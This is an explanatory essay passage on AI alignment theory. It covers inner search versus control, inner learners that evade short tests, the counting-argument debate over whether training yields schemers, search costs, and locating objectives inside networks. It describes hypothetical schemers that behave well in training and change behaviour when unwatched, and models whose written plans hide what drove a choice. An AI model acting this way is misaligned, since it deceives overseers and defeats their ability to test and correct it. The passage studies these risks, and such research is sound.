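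In 2020 Demski applied this distinction to trained models, contrasting inner search with inner control. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only inner search. The categories can overlap. A chess program, for example, has just one game to play but examines many possible moves before each turn. Demski observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

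Demski's main borderline case is the bandit problem. The same arms stay available throughout, as in a search, but each pull wins or loses actual reward, so he classes the problem as control. An agent that tracks the results in its activations and applies a rule to them is therefore an inner controller, whether or not it also searches. Because Demski defines control by what a system achieves, a theorem about matching outputs is enough to show that a network can express an inner controller, but not that it can express inner search.

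Demski thought that a controller without explicit planning could be severely misaligned, but wouldn't reason its way to a deliberate betrayal. He was cautious about this, since nobody understands inner optimisers well. A controller also spends little computation on search, so a training method that prevented inner search by penalising computation might not affect it. He considered a controller that learns more worrying than a thermostat, because it can adapt to new situations and produce behaviour that its designers never saw.

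It can be hard to say when a controller or predictor begins to learn. Demski imagines a model that predicts the weather. If long rainy spells are likely to continue, the model should become more confident of rain with every rainy day, and its predictions will improve as the spell goes on. The model needs only a fixed rule about spells to do this. But if the patterns themselves keep changing, it needs more and more ways to adapt, and at some point it has something like a general learning algorithm.

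### What an inner learner can do that outer training can't

A model trained by gradient descent need not share gradient descent's known weaknesses. Abbe and Sandon's bound on parities applies when the hidden subset has to be found from averaged gradients. A frozen network that reads labelled strings into its activations receives each string separately, so it could run Gaussian elimination and find a subset that its own training method would have missed.

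Outer training would still have to find the elimination procedure, but only once, because the same procedure works for every subset. Difficulty in learning each function directly therefore does not necessarily prevent gradient descent from finding a procedure that learns them.

In experiments, inner learners have done both better and worse than gradient descent. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer, meta-trained on scrambled digits, learned new image tasks better than SGD did with one pass through the same examples. An inner learner can do better because, unlike gradient descent, it only has to work on one family of tasks. But Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers failed to learn parities of two bits out of ten from their prompts, although ordinary gradient descent learned them from the same number of examples.

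So the weaknesses of outer training restrict an inner learner indirectly, by making some learning algorithms hard to find. The algorithm might also be supplied after training, in a prompt. Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed transformer can run an algorithm described in its prompt. Outer training would then only need to produce a model that follows such descriptions. An inner learner also has its own limits, since it can store only as much as its activations hold.

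### What a short test can miss

A model with frozen weights can still learn in its activations, so a test on short inputs may show little about how it behaves on long ones. As an extreme case, suppose a frozen network runs Gaussian elimination perfectly on parities of 100 bits. With 50 random examples it can only guess, because it can work out a new string's label only if that string is a combination of earlier ones, and the chance of this is at most 1 in 2⁵⁰. With 90 examples the chance is still about 1 in 1,000. With 110 examples the network will almost always have identified the subset of bits that determines the labels, and from then on it makes no mistakes.

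A tester who stopped at 90 examples would conclude that the network couldn't learn parities. Extrapolating wouldn't help much, since accuracy stays at almost exactly 50% until shortly before it reaches 100%. Nobody has trained a network like this. Most of the inner learners that researchers have trained improve gradually, which is easier to extrapolate, although a tester still has to know that the improvement is happening.

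Objectives raise a similar problem. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that can pursue its objective through either a simple strategy that suits its designers or a complicated one that doesn't. The model behaves well while it knows only the simple strategy, then switches once it has run long enough to discover the other, even if its weights don't change. They call such a model suboptimality aligned, because it behaves well only as long as it is bad at pursuing its objective.

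Long inputs can also change a model's behaviour simply because they are longer than any it was trained on. This is probably why Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers did badly on sequences longer than those in training. In either case, tests need to cover inputs as long as those the model will receive in use. Operators can also clear a model's activations between tasks. This erases what the model has learned in its activations, but not any notes it has saved somewhere it can read later.

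Continuing to train the weights during use doesn't solve the problem either. On AXRP, Filan asked why engineers couldn't avoid surprises by training on the situations the model will meet. Hubinger replied that even a model that updates on every new input has to respond to that input first. Further training can correct a mistake, which is enough if the mistake is recoverable, but he is concerned about actions so harmful that later training can't undo them.

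### Does the number of possible solutions matter?

A universality theorem describes a huge space of algorithms, which raises the question of what fraction of them would be dangerous. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith makes a well-known argument based on counting possible models. It concerns schemers, which are models that behave well in training so that they can pursue some other goal later. According to Carlsmith, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

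Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They take a network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function can fit the training data and give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems, so nearly every function that fits the data gets nearly all of them wrong. Trained networks nevertheless generalise to new problems.

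Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and others showing that networks can express functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. By deliberately rewarding errors on held-out data, the researchers found weights that gave near-perfect accuracy in training and chance accuracy on new examples. These weights were often close to the ones that ordinary SGD finds. SGD evidently doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

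Hubinger answered that a counting argument should count programs or settings of the weights rather than functions, since many of them can compute the same function. Suppose programs are 100 bits long and the data lie on a straight line. If it takes 20 bits to describe the line, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs compute it. Suppose memorising the data takes 60 bits, and 20 more specify one of about a million ways to behave on other inputs. Each of these million functions has 20 free bits, so together they have 2²⁰ × 2²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ programs. The line therefore has about a trillion times as many programs as all the memorising functions combined.

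Counting in this way correctly predicts that networks generalise. But it gives no quick answer about schemers or inner optimisers, because nobody knows how many settings of a real network's weights produce each kind of model. Hubinger thinks researchers don't understand the space of weights well enough to count effectively, and has relied on simplified models of it instead. The dispute is then about inductive bias again.

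Carlsmith largely agreed that direct evidence about inductive bias would matter more than any count. But he denied that the failure of one counting argument shows much about the next. If you don't know a man's tastes and his town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and one Indian, it's reasonable to guess he ate Chinese. Suppose the town also has more cinemas than golf courses, and you learn that he prefers golf to the cinema. That shouldn't change your guess about the restaurant much. Carlsmith also pointed out that other arguments for scheming don't depend on counting. One is that a model picks up a proxy goal early in training and starts to scheme once it understands its situation.

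Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence about bias. They say deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. They also say networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply when it noticed that nobody was watching. Both points are brief, and neither rests on experiments with models capable of scheming.

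A commenter on their essay cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Placing the coin elsewhere in about 2% of training episodes fixed this, though countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new data. The experiment shows that training can produce the wrong generalisation and that a little extra data can sometimes correct it. It doesn't show that the agent had an inner objective, because a mere habit of going right would look the same.

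The dispute continued in *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), which compares it with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the midpoint at random within the circle. "A random chord" has no definite meaning until the method of choosing it is specified, and the essay argues that the same is true of "a random goal".

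One reader objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method of sampling goals. The essay's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs. The selection process matters far more than the fraction. Still, the author accepted that such counts provide some evidence when we know little else, which is a weaker conclusion than Belrose and Pope's.

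Counting does work for Goel and colleagues' procedure. It draws the shared weights uniformly from a finite list, so the chance of drawing an algorithm is exactly the fraction of settings that carry it out. This isn't true of ordinary gradient descent. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, transformers trained on enough regression tasks came to predict like ridge regression, although a predictor tied to the training tasks would have had a lower loss. The researchers needed the experiments to discover this, because they would not have predicted it from a count of solutions or from the training objective.

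### The cost of search

Search takes computation, and a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount. In a chess position with 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 ways to play the next four turns. A network with 15 layers can take only 15 steps in sequence. It can examine several lines in parallel, but each one takes up activations, so a wide search within a single pass needs many activations. Hubinger and colleagues argue that engineers at the time used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which generally favours models made of well-tuned rules of thumb.

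Recurrence relaxes the limit. The Sokoban player, for example, solves more levels when it has extra time to think. Written reasoning also relaxes the limit for language models. Every token that a model writes passes through all its layers, and later tokens can depend on it. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore use up to a million layers in sequence. Kim and Suzuki's result on parities shows how much intermediate steps can affect what a model can learn through training.

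A language model can also search in its written reasoning, by proposing several plans, comparing them with a stated goal and choosing the best. This comes close to meeting Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, if the written text counts as part of the system. It differs from a search hidden in the activations in two ways that matter for safety. The goal may come from the user's instructions, and people can read at least some of the search. But they can't read the computation that produces each token, so a written plan may leave out part of what determined the choice.

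### Looking for an objective inside the network

If neither universality nor counting can show which objectives training produces, the alternative is to look for them in trained models. But finding something that resembles an objective may not be enough to predict what a model will do. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system has an explicit objective and searches for a plan that meets it, but its behaviour depends on which plans the language model tends to propose as well as on the classifier's estimates.

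They argue that raising N would mostly produce plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. It wouldn't produce a plan to hack the server or blackmail the hospital, because nothing in the classifier's training data would make such a plan score best. The patient might still die without an operation, so this isn't a general argument for safety. But it does weaken the inference that a system with an internal score will determinedly pursue whatever that score is supposed to measure.

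Sandmann and colleagues' 2025 work on Leela gives a real example of that gap. They selected hard puzzles that the network got wrong even though one of its intermediate layers had favoured the correct move. In nearly all of these failures, the network's estimate of its winning chances also favoured the correct move. A researcher who had found only that estimate might have called it the network's objective and wrongly predicted that the network would solve these puzzles.

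Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would produce a separate "goal slot", where someone could swap in a new goal and the rest of the model would pursue it equally well. A planner that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current one, which uses up capacity. The Sokoban player seems to support this. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found in 2025 that the same activations store a route and determine whether the network chooses it, so its preferences are part of its planning mechanism.

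Carlsmith replied that some goals play a clearer role than this. A person who books a flight because she wants to be in New York represents both that goal and how the flight serves it, and both representations help to explain what she does. He thinks that if future models reason about their goals in the same way, it won't matter much whether the goals occupy a separate slot. A search for inner objectives would then have to include what a model writes and remembers over a long task, as well as its activations at a single moment.

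Findings about one network may not carry over to another. The main planning mechanisms also appeared in the other Sokoban players that Taufeeque and colleagues examined. But the recurrent networks that Tenenbaum and McCoy compared in 2026 represented the same tasks in different ways, despite sharing an architecture and a training objective. If learned objectives vary as much as these representations, researchers would have to examine each model separately, even when models share a design and training and behave alike in every test.
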